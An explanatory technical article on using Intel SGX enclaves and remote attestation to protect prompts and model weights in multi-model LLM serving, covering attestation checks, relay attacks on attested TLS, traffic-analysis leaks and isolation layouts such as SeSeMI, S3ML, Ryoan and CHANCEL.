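# Intel SGX enclaves for isolating user inputs in multi-model LLM inference, and their side-channel weaknesses

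## What an SGX enclave is and what serving language models asks of it

Software Guard Extensions (SGX) is a set of instructions in some Intel processors that lets a program turn part of its own memory into an enclave, a region that the processor encrypts and prevents all outside software, including the operating system, from accessing. Developers have mostly used enclaves to protect small secrets, such as encryption keys, on machines they do not control. Language models raise the same problem with much larger secrets. Suppose a hospital rents a language-model service to draft discharge letters. A clinician's prompt contains a patient's name, diagnosis and medication. The prompt goes to a server in another company's data centre, where a small program called the router picks one of several models to write the letter, and another model may check the draft before it is returned. The hospital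 does not want the company that runs the server, or the other customers on it, to read the prompt.

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on the network and on disk, but a model computes on unencrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the prompt before running the model. An administrator of the machine can then copy the prompt out of memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area that protects code and data from the machine's administrator, and SGX is one kind.

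### How an enclave comes into being and runs

An enclave sits inside an ordinary program. *Introduction to Intel Software Guard Extensions*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, describes it as a stretch of the application's address space with its own code, heap, stack and table of entry points. Its contents are held in 4-kilobyte pages in a reserved part of physical memory, the enclave page cache (EPC). Lecture slides from the University of Connecticut explain an enclave's whole life in terms of allocating those pages, from creation and loading through initialization and use to teardown.

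The host (the operating system, hypervisor and operator of the machine) does the building. In Intel's overview of the life cycle, privileged software runs the instructions that create and fill an enclave, while the application runs the ones that enter and leave it. So the party that the enclave will shut out is also the party that assembles it, which works only because the processor keeps a record of the assembly:

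1. With the instruction ECREATE, the operating system fixes the enclave's address range. The processor sets up a control structure that no software can access directly. One field in it, MRENCLAVE, will hold the enclave's measurement, a running cryptographic hash of how the host built it.
2. With EADD, the operating system copies a page from ordinary memory into the EPC. The processor adds the page's position and permissions to the measurement.
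3. With EEXTEND, the processor hashes 256 bytes of the page's contents into the measurement. Covering a full page takes sixteen such steps. The developer chooses which pages to measure in this way.
4. With EINIT, the processor locks the measurement. Any attempt to run the enclave's code before this point causes a fault.

A dishonest host can still load altered code, but doing so changes the measurement. A remote user can detect the change through remote attestation, a signed report of which code runs in the enclave and on what platform. Everything the host loads while building the enclave passes through ordinary memory in readable form, so the enclave contains no secrets at first. The hospital's prompts, and the model's weights if their owner wants them kept private, have to arrive after EINIT, over an encrypted connection whose keys exist only inside the enclave.

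The application enters the finished enclave by executing EENTER, which jumps to an entry point that the developer fixed in advance, so outside code cannot jump into the middle of a function. Each thread that enters needs its own control structure inside the enclave, so the number of these structures limits how many threads can run there at once. EEXIT returns control to the application. An interrupt or fault causes an asynchronous exit, in which the processor saves the thread's registers inside the enclave, clears them so that the operating system cannot read their contents, and hands over control. ERESUME later resumes the thread where it stopped. When the enclave is no longer needed, EREMOVE frees its pages for another enclave.

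The processor protects an enclave's contents in two ways. It checks each memory access and blocks any that reaches into the enclave from outside software. It also encrypts enclave data on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back, which protects the data from someone who reads the memory chips directly. The data is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, and enclaves share most of that hardware with every other program on the chip.

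### What stays in the host's hands

An enclave has no operating system of its own and depends on the host for nearly everything except computation. The host controls when each enclave thread runs, on which core and for how long, and it can interrupt a thread at any time.

The host also maintains the page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones. The processor checks each translation for enclave memory, so the host cannot swap one enclave page for another undetected. However, the host can mark a page as absent, which causes a fault when the enclave next accesses it. The fault shows the host which page the program needed and when, even though the enclave's data stays encrypted.

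Input and output go through the host as well. Enclave code cannot call the operating system directly; it has to leave the enclave, let the application make the call, and then treat the result as untrusted. The hospital's encrypted connection must therefore end inside the enclave, or the host can read the prompt as it arrives. Even if it does, the host still sees the size and timing of every message. A service that streams its answer a few words at a time sends many small messages, and their timing follows the pace at which the model generates text.

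### What happens to a prompt inside a model

A language model works on numbers, so the serving software first tokenizes the prompt: it splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The program then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, often several thousand, that represents the token to the rest of the network. The embeddings are stored in a large table with one row for each token in the vocabulary, so for token 5,021 the program reads row 5,021. The memory address therefore depends directly on the user's text, which is a weakness when the adversary controls the program's page tables.

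The model then passes all the prompt's tokens through its layers together, a phase called prefill. In the attention step of each layer, the program computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and uses the results to weight those tokens' values. Later tokens will need the same keys and values, so the server stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

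Decode produces the answer one token at a time. The model runs each new token through the embedding lookup and all the layers, adds the token's keys and values to the cache, and produces the next token. These steps repeat until the answer ends, whereas prefill runs once per prompt. In most models, each repetition reads nearly all the weights.

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's shape:

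bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, and a prompt of 4,000 tokens takes about half a gigabyte. All of this data needs the same protection as the prompt because it derives from the user's text. The model's weights take about 16 gigabytes at the same precision. An encryption key, by contrast, takes 32 bytes, and a program can handle it in a few well-studied routines. Serving a language model means keeping gigabytes of sensitive data in the enclave for as long as a conversation lasts, and processing it with code that engineers wrote for speed.

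### Several models and three parties

Multi-model inference uses several models behind one service to answer requests. A router usually picks a specialised model to answer each request, and sometimes a judge model scores or compares the answers. In the hospital's case, the router might recognise a discharge letter and choose a model trained on clinical text, and the judge might check the draft for missing medication.

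Such a service creates more places where the prompt exists in readable form. The router, the chosen model and the judge all need the text. Models from different families have different vocabularies, so the software for each one tokenizes the text again, and each model fills its own KV cache. The choice of model can also reveal what the prompt is about. If the service keeps an oncology model in a separate enclave, a host that schedules the enclaves can notice that this enclave became busy after the hospital's message arrived, without decrypting the message. This is an inference from the host's control over scheduling, not a demonstrated attack, but it requires only access that the SGX design leaves to the host.

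This arrangement has three parties. The user, here the hospital, wants to hide its prompts and the answers. The model owner, who paid for the training, wants to hide the weights from both the operator and the users. The operator runs the machines and has no secrets of its own in the enclave, but it has to host code that it cannot inspect while the code runs. The operating system can still limit or stop an enclave, which has only the privileges of an ordinary application, and this partly addresses the operator's concern. One company may fill two of these roles, as when a laboratory serves its own models from its own data centre. A user who distrusts the operator then has the same reasons to distrust the owner. The user also shares the service or the machine with other tenants, which may be individual users or organisations, and any of them might spy on the others.

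The interests of user and owner can conflict over the code in the enclave. If the owner writes that code, the hospital needs assurance that it does not secretly send prompts out of the enclave. A measurement identifies the code exactly, but it provides that assurance only if the hospital, or somebody it trusts, has read the program that produces the measurement. The owner may not want to publish that program.

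### What SGX promises and what it leaves to developers

A threat model states which adversaries a security design is supposed to withstand. According to Costan and Devadas in *Intel SGX Explained*, SGX aims to provide confidentiality and integrity on a computer where all the privileged software, including the kernel and hypervisor, may be malicious. Few security designs assume such a powerful adversary. The hospital has to trust the processor and its microcode, Intel as the maker of both, and all the code inside the enclave, but not the operator's staff, their software or an intruder who has taken over the server.

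SGX does not guarantee availability, because the host can refuse to run an enclave or stop it partway through. It also does not correct bugs in the enclave's own code, so an inference server that mistakenly returns one user's text to another will still do so inside an enclave.

The most important exclusion for prompts is side channels, which are indirect signals, such as timing or the order of memory accesses, that reveal data without anyone reading it directly. Intel has long told developers that SGX does not itself protect against side channels and that enclave developers have to deal with them. One argument for this position is that enclaves share caches and other circuits with the rest of the processor, and closing every indirect signal in hardware would slow all programs, including those that handle no secrets. Cryptographers also know how to write data-oblivious code, whose sequence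 of memory accesses does not depend on secret data, and it is reasonable to expect this for a routine of a few hundred lines.

Intel leaves programmers to keep an enclave's memory accesses independent of secret data, which is especially hard for a language model. A plain embedding lookup breaks this rule on its first access because the address it reads depends on the user's token, and the people who deploy an inference library seldom wrote it. Attestation does not help, since it can confirm that the expected code is running but not that the code is free of leaks. Costan, Lebedev and Devadas call SGX's threat model "complex but insufficient" in *Secure Processors Part I*. They compare it with Sanctum, an MIT processor design that they say gives stronger guarantees against software attacks while leaving the programmer's task much the same. Sanctum is a research design, however, so a hospital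 that rents an SGX server today still relies on programmers to prevent these leaks.

### Protected virtual machines and confidential GPUs

Intel's enabling guide defines Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) as hardware isolation of individual virtual machines, whereas SGX protects part of a process. Anil Rao, an Intel vice president, told Dark Reading that the TDX boundary includes the guest operating system and its applications and excludes the cloud provider and other tenants. An inference server can run inside with little or no change, but the user has to trust a complete operating system along with the model. Intel (2026) labels SGX "application isolation" and TDX "virtual machine isolation" in its platform security report. A host can interfere with a virtual machine in different ways than with an enclave, so an attack result on TDX may suggest a weakness in SGX but does not establish one.

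Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which SGX does not cover because an enclave protects only memory that the main processor manages. A confidential GPU has its own TEE, which keeps the host out of the GPU's memory, and it encrypts the data it exchanges with the protected software on the main processor. Intel describes pairing such GPUs with TDX, which protects data on the main processor while the GPU's TEE protects data on the GPU. An extension, TDX Connect, covers the link between them. Xeon 6 processors have the hardware for TDX Connect, but customers also need support in the attached devices and the host's software, which is still arriving. Microsoft's *Advancing confidential computing with Intel TDX* (November 2026) reported a first demonstration of a standard protocol for trusted device connections, at up to 400 gigabits per second, on the hardware that handles networking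 and storage in Microsoft's cloud.

### From desktop feature to phase-out

Intel described SGX publicly in 2013 and first shipped it in 2015, in the sixth generation of its Core processors for personal computers. It listed the feature as deprecated in the eleventh and twelfth generations, so newer PCs could no longer play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs with licensed software, which relied on enclaves for copy protection. In January 2022 Intel said it had moved its client processors to other security technologies, but promised that SGX was "full steam ahead" on Xeon, its server line. By then the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors had brought SGX to mainstream servers in a changed form, Scalable SGX. This version has far larger enclave memory but protects it less well against replay, in which an attacker replaces the current encrypted value with an old one. Running a whole language model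 in an enclave would be largely impractical without the larger memory.

TDX followed one server generation later, in early 2023, with the launch of the fourth-generation Xeon (SecurityWeek, *Intel Adds TDX to Confidential Computing Portfolio*). Intel sold both technologies for a few years, then announced in its newsroom on 9 October 2026 that SGX would end. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, the Diamond Rapids generation will be the last to include SGX, and Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX*, a Russian report on Intel's statement, adds that security updates will continue over the same period. Diamond Rapids is not yet on sale. Roach (2026), in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo*, found a working server at a partner's stand at a supercomputing show in November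 and gives 2027 as the launch year.

The reasons have more to do with convenience than with any attack. Antipov cites the work of adapting programs to enclaves, which is manageable for a small critical component but much less so across thousands of virtual servers. Antipov also cites the spread of TDX, which Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Alibaba Cloud all offer. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) interprets the decision as a tacit admission that Intel's rival AMD made the better choice for hosting companies by protecting whole virtual machines.

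The 2026 paper *CCX*, which presents a way to run unmodified SGX applications on Arm processors, nonetheless describes SGX as still widely used in the cloud, including for payment processing and private communication. It attributes this to the small amount of code that an enclave's users have to trust. TDX does not share that advantage. Antipov notes that organisations that use SGX to check particular software components will have to rethink their designs and confirm that the new model still meets their old requirements. After moving to TDX, a hospital that now checks the measurement of one inference program would also have to establish that it can trust the operating system underneath.

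## How a user checks an enclave before sending a prompt

Before the hospital's client program sends a patient's details to a rented server, it needs evidence that the expected program is running there in a genuine enclave. Remote attestation provides this evidence as a signed document called a quote. The client requests the quote, checks it, and sends the prompt only after every check has passed.

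### How the server produces a quote

The evidence starts with MRENCLAVE, the measurement that the processor locked when the host finished building the enclave. When the enclave executes the EREPORT instruction, the processor writes a local report containing MRENCLAVE, the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code, the processor's patch level, and 64 bytes that the enclave can fill with its own data. The processor also adds an authentication code, computed with a key that only one chosen enclave on the same processor can obtain. The host can carry the report from one enclave to another, but any change it makes invalidates the authentication code.

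The hospital does not have that key, so it cannot check a local report. Intel supplies a quoting enclave that runs on the same machine, checks the local report and signs its contents to produce a quote. The signature uses the P-256 elliptic curve, according to documentation from enclaive, a vendor of confidential-computing software. Another Intel enclave, the provisioning certification enclave, certifies the quoting enclave's key with a key specific to that processor. Intel issues a certificate for the processor's key, and the chain of certificates ends at Intel's SGX root certificate, which the client already holds.

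The client then makes five checks:

1. It follows the signatures from the quote up to Intel's root certificate and confirms that Intel has revoked nothing along the way.
2. It compares MRENCLAVE with the value for the approved program.
3. It confirms that the enclave is not in debug mode, which would let the host read the enclave's memory.
4. It compares the platform's patch level with Intel's reference data.
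5. It checks that the 64 bytes of enclave data match the connection it is using.

Intel calls its software for this process Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). An organisation can use DCAP to run its own verifier, with certificates, revocation lists and patch data that it downloads from Intel. The older method, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), relied on an Intel service to check a group signature, which showed that a genuine Intel processor had signed without revealing which one. Intel discontinued that service on 2 April 2025. The change mainly affected older machines, because the third-generation Xeon Scalable processors that brought large enclave memory to mainstream servers never supported EPID. Intel expects to stop updating the Windows version of DCAP by the end of 2026, while the Linux version continues.

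### Why the patch level matters

A valid signature can come from a processor with a known flaw, and some flaws have let attackers steal attestation keys. When Intel fixes a flaw that affects enclaves, it publishes new reference data, which a verifier can use to give the platform a status such as UpToDate or OutOfDate. According to Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*, verifiers set to request "early" data get it on the day of disclosure, but the default data follows 12 months later.

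One example is Indirect Target Selection, a branch-prediction flaw that affected SGX on third-generation Xeon servers. Intel disclosed it on 13 May 2025, but the default data did not reflect it until 13 May 2026. During that year, a hospital that used the default data could have accepted an unpatched server as up to date. The delay gives operators time to install fixes, which can be disruptive. To make this fix appear in quotes without rebooting, an operator has to shut down every enclave on the machine, run an update instruction and restart the enclaves. An inference service would then have to reload its models.

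### Tying the quote to the connection

The enclave generates a key pair in its own memory and puts a hash of the public key in its report's 64-byte data field, so the quote covers the key as well as the code. Otherwise, a dishonest host could run the approved enclave, obtain a genuine quote from it, and send the hospital that quote with the host's own encryption key. The certificates, measurement and patch level would all pass, and the host would be able to decrypt the prompt.

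*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) describes RA-TLS, a widely used way to do this that builds on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web connections. The server puts the quote in its TLS certificate, and the client checks it with extra code that standard TLS libraries can call while setting up the connection. The client also needs to know that the quote is recent. *SinClave* (2023) describes a general procedure in which the client sends a nonce, a random number used once, and expects the evidence to include it. If all the checks pass, the client encrypts the prompt with keys it shares with the enclave. The host forwards the encrypted prompt but cannot read it, and the prompt is first decrypted inside the enclave.

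The client has to finish checking before it sends anything. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that existing attested gateways for language models verify only after the client has sent its request, when a failed check can no longer protect the prompt. Their router, AEGIS, comes with a small client program that withholds the request until the check succeeds. The router adds about six milliseconds per request. They built it on a widely available cloud enclave platform and did not demonstrate it on SGX. Checking before sending should also work with SGX, which provides the measurement, signature and enclave-supplied data that the design needs.

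### How the model owner uses the same check

The model owner can use attestation to keep the weights secret from the operator. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design for protected virtual machines and confidential GPUs in which the owner encrypts the weights before handing them over. The operator can store and copy the encrypted files but cannot use them. When the protected software starts, it sends attestation evidence to the owner, who sends the decryption key only if the evidence passes. The software then decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The user separately checks that the machine runs the approved model and inference code.

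The same procedure works for an SGX enclave, since Intel describes sending secrets directly to an enclave after attestation. Only a short key has to travel over the attested connection, however large the weights are. The owner risks more than the user does in a single exchange, because a mistaken check by the owner can release the whole model permanently, while one by the hospital exposes only the prompts it sends to that server. An owner therefore has good reason to demand the newest patches even if some users accept older ones.

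### Checking several enclaves

If the router, the clinical model and the judge run in separate enclaves, the hospital can check each one itself. It then relies on nobody else's verification code, but it has to keep up with a new measurement every time the operator updates a model. It also has to make its checks apply to the connections that carry the prompt, because a quote from the clinical model's enclave does not help if the router forwards the prompt to another machine. The hospital's client would have to send the prompt directly to the chosen model, or tell the router which enclaves' keys it has accepted.

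Alternatively, the hospital checks one enclave, which checks the others on its behalf. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a system, which summarises messages using Nvidia GPUs and virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP. The user's phone attests an orchestrator, which attests the machines that run the models. With each request, the phone sends its minimum patch levels and the keys it trusts for signing software records. The orchestrator combines these with its own rules and applies the stricter patch level, so the user's requirements also apply to machines that the phone never contacts.

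Applying this design to SGX is an inference. It would require the measured contents of the first enclave, the router, to determine which other enclaves it accepts. If the host could supply the list of accepted enclaves later, it could add one that copies prompts without changing the router's measurement. Building the list into the router's code prevents this, but then every model update changes the measurement. Developers can avoid this by building in a public key and accepting any list signed with the matching private key, but users must then trust whoever holds that private key. Enclaves on the same processor can verify each other with local reports, without quotes.

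The hospital needs a chain of checks that covers every model that processes the prompt, not only the router. AEGIS passes requests to ordinary model providers, which receive the prompt in plaintext, and Xie and colleagues assume that those providers are honest.

### What a valid quote does not prove

The measurement still matches if the approved program has bugs or writes every prompt to a log that the operator can read, so somebody has to read the source code, build it and confirm that the result has the expected measurement. This is feasible for AEGIS, whose trusted path is 851 lines long. In a small pilot, Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of AEGIS's rules. One AI coding agent found eight of them, and another found all ten. A complete inference engine is far larger, so the pilot is weak evidence of how well such a review would work there.

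A program can also depend on data that the measurement does not cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems that the security firm found in Meta's system before launch, eight of them severe. One involved configuration settings loaded after the measurement, which an insider could have used to load malicious code that recorded every message without making attestation fail. Another flaw let a server with compromised firmware report a false patch level, because the client took the level from the firmware instead of from AMD's signed certificate. Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

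The audit covered AMD hardware, and some of its findings have no direct counterpart in an SGX enclave, such as false hardware descriptions that the host passes to a guest operating system. The configuration problem probably applies to SGX too, because an enclave can also read unmeasured settings from the host. *SinClave* describes an attack on SGX in which the attacker gets a user's secrets by misusing an enclave that the user trusts.

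*Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that attestation covers the processor model, microcode and initial software state but contains no evidence of the processor's location. An enclave in an attacker's workshop can produce a quote as valid as one from a guarded data centre, even though someone with physical access could steal the attestation keys.

### Diversion and relay attacks

In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority confirms that the server belongs to a named site. Intel's RA-TLS replaces that certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed the protocol formally in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* and found that an attacker can divert a connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. The diversion doesn't expose the prompt while that TEE is intact, but an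 attacker who has compromised one such TEE could use it to read connections meant for all the others. Intel designed RA-TLS for SGX, so the finding applies directly to SGX, although it concerns the protocol and does not demonstrate a break-in at a running service.

In a related attack, the client receives genuine evidence from one machine but encrypts its data for another. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, studied systems that produce attestation evidence during the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches protocol models for attacks, to test seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The server sends its evidence before the key that will encrypt the user's data exists, so the evidence cannot cover that key.

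The difficulty of the attack depends on what the evidence covers. If it includes only the client's nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine enclave and pass the answer back, as Sardar (2026) outlined at an internet-standards meeting in July. If it includes the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, this key can leak only through a physical attack. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues disagree because faulty random-number generation can make keys predictable without anyone touching the machine. Their examples use TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, but the flaw is in the connection protocol, so an SGX service that uses the same method is probably vulnerable too.

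Vendors have responded unevenly. Cocos AI, which makes confidential computing software, published an advisory in March 2026 and two more in August, both rated critical. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Cocos AI developers Oina and Miladinovic, describes a stronger binding to the TLS session. Privasys moved to attestation after the handshake in September, the remedy that Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend. They listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's system as still vulnerable that month. Meta updated its white paper on 20 October, but the paper still describes evidence that covers the client's nonce and the server's public key, one of the seven combinations that failed.

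Van Lare (2026), a vice president at the confidential-computing company Anjuna, stresses in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the hardware and the quotes remain sound. Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave first, giving it a secret, and using that secret to set up the connection. This stops an impostor that cannot attest, but the client could still be diverted to a compromised machine that can, so it also needs to know which machines belong to the service. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse their own machines so that clients can identify them.

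### What encrypted traffic still reveals

Even when every check succeeds, the host and anyone else watching the network can see the size and timing of the encrypted messages. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether that information is enough to identify a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the streamed answers. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

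For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. Guessing would score about 50%, and the score for the most resistant model was 71%. McDonald and Bar Or also estimated the results if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that the classifier would catch 5–20% of the target conversations with 100% precision.

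That projection is less certain than it looks. At this ratio, precision follows from recall and the false-alarm rate:

precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-alarm rate)

Several models drop to exactly 10.5% precision at 50% recall, which corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A score of 100% therefore seems to mean no false alarms in a test of that size. An actual false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would probably have gone unnoticed, yet it would cut precision at 20% recall to about 17%. The attack clearly picks up a real signal, but the test was too small to show that it could monitor a whole population almost without error.

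The defences helped only partly, and they had unusually little effect on GPT-4o mini. There, adding random padding to each message lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Grouping worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed countermeasures after McDonald and Bar Or collected their data.

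These experiments used ordinary commercial services, not SGX. The same leak should occur with an enclave, because it encrypts the content of its messages but does not change their length or timing unless its developers add padding or delays.

With several models, traffic can also reveal which one answered. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models, also without enclaves. From encrypted traffic alone, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of prompt was sent with 76.7%. In separate tests with teams of AI agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task a team was working on with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it could still detect the task from one agent's traffic. The classifier chose from a fixed list of possible answers, which is easier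 than identifying traffic on an open network. But an operator usually knows which models it hosts, and identifying a specialised one hints at the prompt's subject. Meta says it designed its system to hide the size of the traffic between the orchestrator and any models that classify the user's input, so that observers cannot infer the classification.

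## Keeping users and models apart

Attestation and encryption bring a user's prompt into an enclave without exposing it to the host. But any code in an enclave can read all of that enclave's memory, including other users' prompts and the models' weights. Designers therefore have to choose carefully what to put in the same enclave. Bugs in serving software can expose one user's data to another. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 caching bug that showed some ChatGPT users the chat titles and histories of others.

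### One prompt through four layouts

Suppose the router sends the hospital's prompt to two models, one trained on clinical letters and the other on medication. Each drafts a letter and passes it, with the prompt, to a judge model, which returns the better letter to the hospital. The prompt then exists in readable form in at least seven places: the router's input buffer, and the token list and KV cache of each of the three models. The drafts repeat much of the prompt, and the models' intermediate results derive from it. Every layout has all these copies, but the layout determines which enclave holds each one and whose data lies beside it.

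The service also needs a session key for each encrypted connection and each model owner's key for decrypting the weights. The table leaves out the processor's attestation keys and treats the router as ordinary code without secret weights.

| Layout | Enclaves that hold the prompt | Keys needed | What an attacker can read after taking over an enclave | What the service duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
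| One per user | One, with the router and all three models | One session key, three weight keys | One user's data and all three models' weights | All weights and code, for every user |
| One per model | Four: the router and each model | Six session keys, three weight keys | Data of every user it is serving, and at most one model's weights | Inference code, but not weights |
| One shared, with software walls | One | One session key per user, three weight keys | One user's data if the walls hold, otherwise everything | Private working memory for each user |
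| Fresh or reset for each request | One | One session key, three weight keys, all fetched again if the enclave is fresh | One request's data and all three models' weights | Start-up or clean-up work, and weights for each simultaneous request |

Separate enclaves for each user give the strongest protection against other users, because the processor prevents one enclave from reading another. However, each enclave needs its own copy of the model, which takes a lot of memory. Li, Gim and Zhong (2024) calculate in *Confidential Prompting* that a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 26 gigabytes, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes can hold only three copies.

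Using one enclave per model avoids that overhead but puts different users' data in the same enclave. A bug in the clinical model's server exposes the prompts and KV caches of everyone it is serving, though not the prompts that the router sent elsewhere. A bug in the router is worse because every prompt passes through it. This layout does suit model owners who distrust each other, since neither can read the other's weights.

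A malicious model server is harder to contain than a buggy one. Enclave code can write to the ordinary memory of its process, which the host can read, so a malicious server could copy the prompt out in any of the four layouts. Dividing the work among enclaves only limits how many prompts the server receives. To stop it from passing them on, someone must inspect its code or a sandbox must control everything it writes.

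Resetting an enclave after each request removes the previous user's data, but only if an attacker cannot interfere with the reset. An attacker who controls the whole program can skip the clean-up and wait for the next user. A fresh enclave avoids this problem because the host has to rebuild it from measured code.

### One user and one model at a time

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SeSeMI*, describe an SGX system for serverless inference, in which a cloud provider starts and stops server programs as requests arrive. A user cannot attest an enclave that does not exist yet. SeSeMI therefore has a permanent enclave, KeyService, which the hospital attests once and which then attests the others:

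1. The model owner encrypts the weights, uploads them to the cloud and gives the model key to KeyService. The owner also lists the users who may use the model and the enclave measurement it may run under.
2. The hospital gives KeyService a request key and specifies one model and one measurement for which it is valid.
3. The hospital encrypts a request and sends it. The cloud provider starts an enclave or chooses one that is already running.
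4. The enclave and KeyService attest each other. KeyService releases the model key and the request key only if the owner and the hospital have both approved this combination.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and the request, runs the model, and encrypts the result with the request key.

For the discharge letter, the hospital would register an entry for each of the three models. SeSeMI returns every result to the user, so the hospital's client would have to send the drafts to the judge. KeyService adds only 860 lines of code to its libraries, but it holds everyone's keys. Hu and colleagues suggest running several KeyServices to separate users.

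Each model enclave loads one model and stores one pair of keys, which is meant to keep different users' requests from running in it at the same time. Several requests from the same user can run in parallel. The published pseudocode has a lock for changing the model but none for changing the user, so a reviewer would need to check that one user's requests finish before another's begin.

A stricter setting processes one request at a time, fetches the keys again for each request, and clears the working memory afterwards. Hu and colleagues measured the slowdown on Xeon servers with three image classifiers. The time per request rose from 66 to 268 milliseconds for MobileNet, from 389 to 588 for DenseNet, and from 983 to 1,265 for ResNet. The added 200–280 milliseconds quadrupled MobileNet's time but increased ResNet's by only 29%, so a language model that takes several seconds to answer might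 slow down proportionally less. However, a language model has a much larger working memory to clear, and processing one request at a time would prevent batching, in which a server computes several users' tokens together to work faster.

Starting a new enclave for each request takes more time and memory than reusing or sharing one. A MobileNet request ran up to 21 times faster in an enclave with everything loaded than in one that had to start from nothing. Sharing an enclave among four parallel requests reduced memory use over time by 59% for DenseNet and 48% for ResNet, compared with one request per enclave.

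SeSeMI's scheduler, FnPacker, places rarely used models on the same server instances. In one test, a user tried five models in turn, three of which had no running instance. When each model had its own instance, those three each took more than nine seconds to respond. With FnPacker, one took ten seconds and the other two took about two seconds each. FnPacker runs outside the enclaves and can read which model each request needs. Hu and colleagues do not consider this information sensitive, although the choice of model can be a clue to a prompt's subject.

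*S3ML* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses the one-enclave-per-model layout and runs several identical copies of each model server to share the load. All copies have the same private key, so the load balancer can send an encrypted request to any of them. A separate key service, also in enclaves, generates that key. The user attests the key service and tells it which measurement the model server should have. Each new copy creates a temporary key pair and sends the key service the public key with its attestation evidence. If the evidence passes, the key service encrypts the shared private key with the temporary public key and sends it to that copy. The user obtains the matching certificate and opens a TLS connection that ends inside one of the copies.

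The key service keeps its records encrypted on ordinary storage. To survive a power failure, it seals the storage key, which means encrypting it with a key that only the same processor can derive.

This arrangement makes it easy to replace a failed server, but an attacker who extracts the private key from one copy can impersonate the whole cluster. S3ML is also designed for servers that keep no state between requests, whereas a chat service normally keeps a KV cache. The load balancer would have to send every request in a conversation to the same copy, or another copy would have to repeat the prefill.

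### Sandboxes for untrusted code

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) puts each untrusted program module in a sandbox, which is trusted software that confines other code, and runs each sandbox in its own SGX enclave. The enclave keeps the host out, and the sandbox stops the module from sending the user's data to the host. A hospital could therefore use a company's secret code without inspecting it. The hospital would have to trust SGX and the sandbox, whose measurement it can check.

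Before loading a module, Ryoan disassembles its machine code and rejects any code that could reach outside the module's memory. Ryoan handles most system calls itself, because a malicious module could encode a prompt in the number and size of its calls. For the same reason, it requires the output size to depend only on the input size, according to a fixed rule. Each module processes an input once, and Ryoan then clears the module's memory so that the module cannot retain any data.

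The user decides how the modules connect. A master enclave starts them and forwards their attestations, so the hospital could specify the router, the two models and the judge as four modules and check the whole chain before sending a prompt. The fixed output size would also hide the letter's length from anyone watching the network, but short letters would have to be padded to the length of the longest. Conversations would be slow because no module could keep its KV cache between messages, so each model would have to process the full history again every time.

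Hunt and colleagues do not address leaks through the hardware. A malicious module could still signal to the host through its page accesses, cache use or running time, although Ryoan limits the running-time signal to one per request. Their case studies included health analysis and machine translation, and they evaluated the prototype partly on SGX hardware and partly in simulation.

Ryoan needs a separate enclave, with its own copy of any common data, for each concurrent user. *CHANCEL* (Ahmad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by isolating users from one another inside one enclave. Each user's request runs in a thread with a private memory region, and all threads can read a common region. CHANCEL's compiler inserts checks that keep memory accesses and jumps within permitted addresses, and it reserves two processor registers to hold those addresses. A second program confirms that the checks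 are present before CHANCEL loads the code. Threads can write to the common region only during start-up or when no requests are in progress. A language-model service could put the weights in the common region and each user's KV cache in a private one, although Ahmad and colleagues did not test this.

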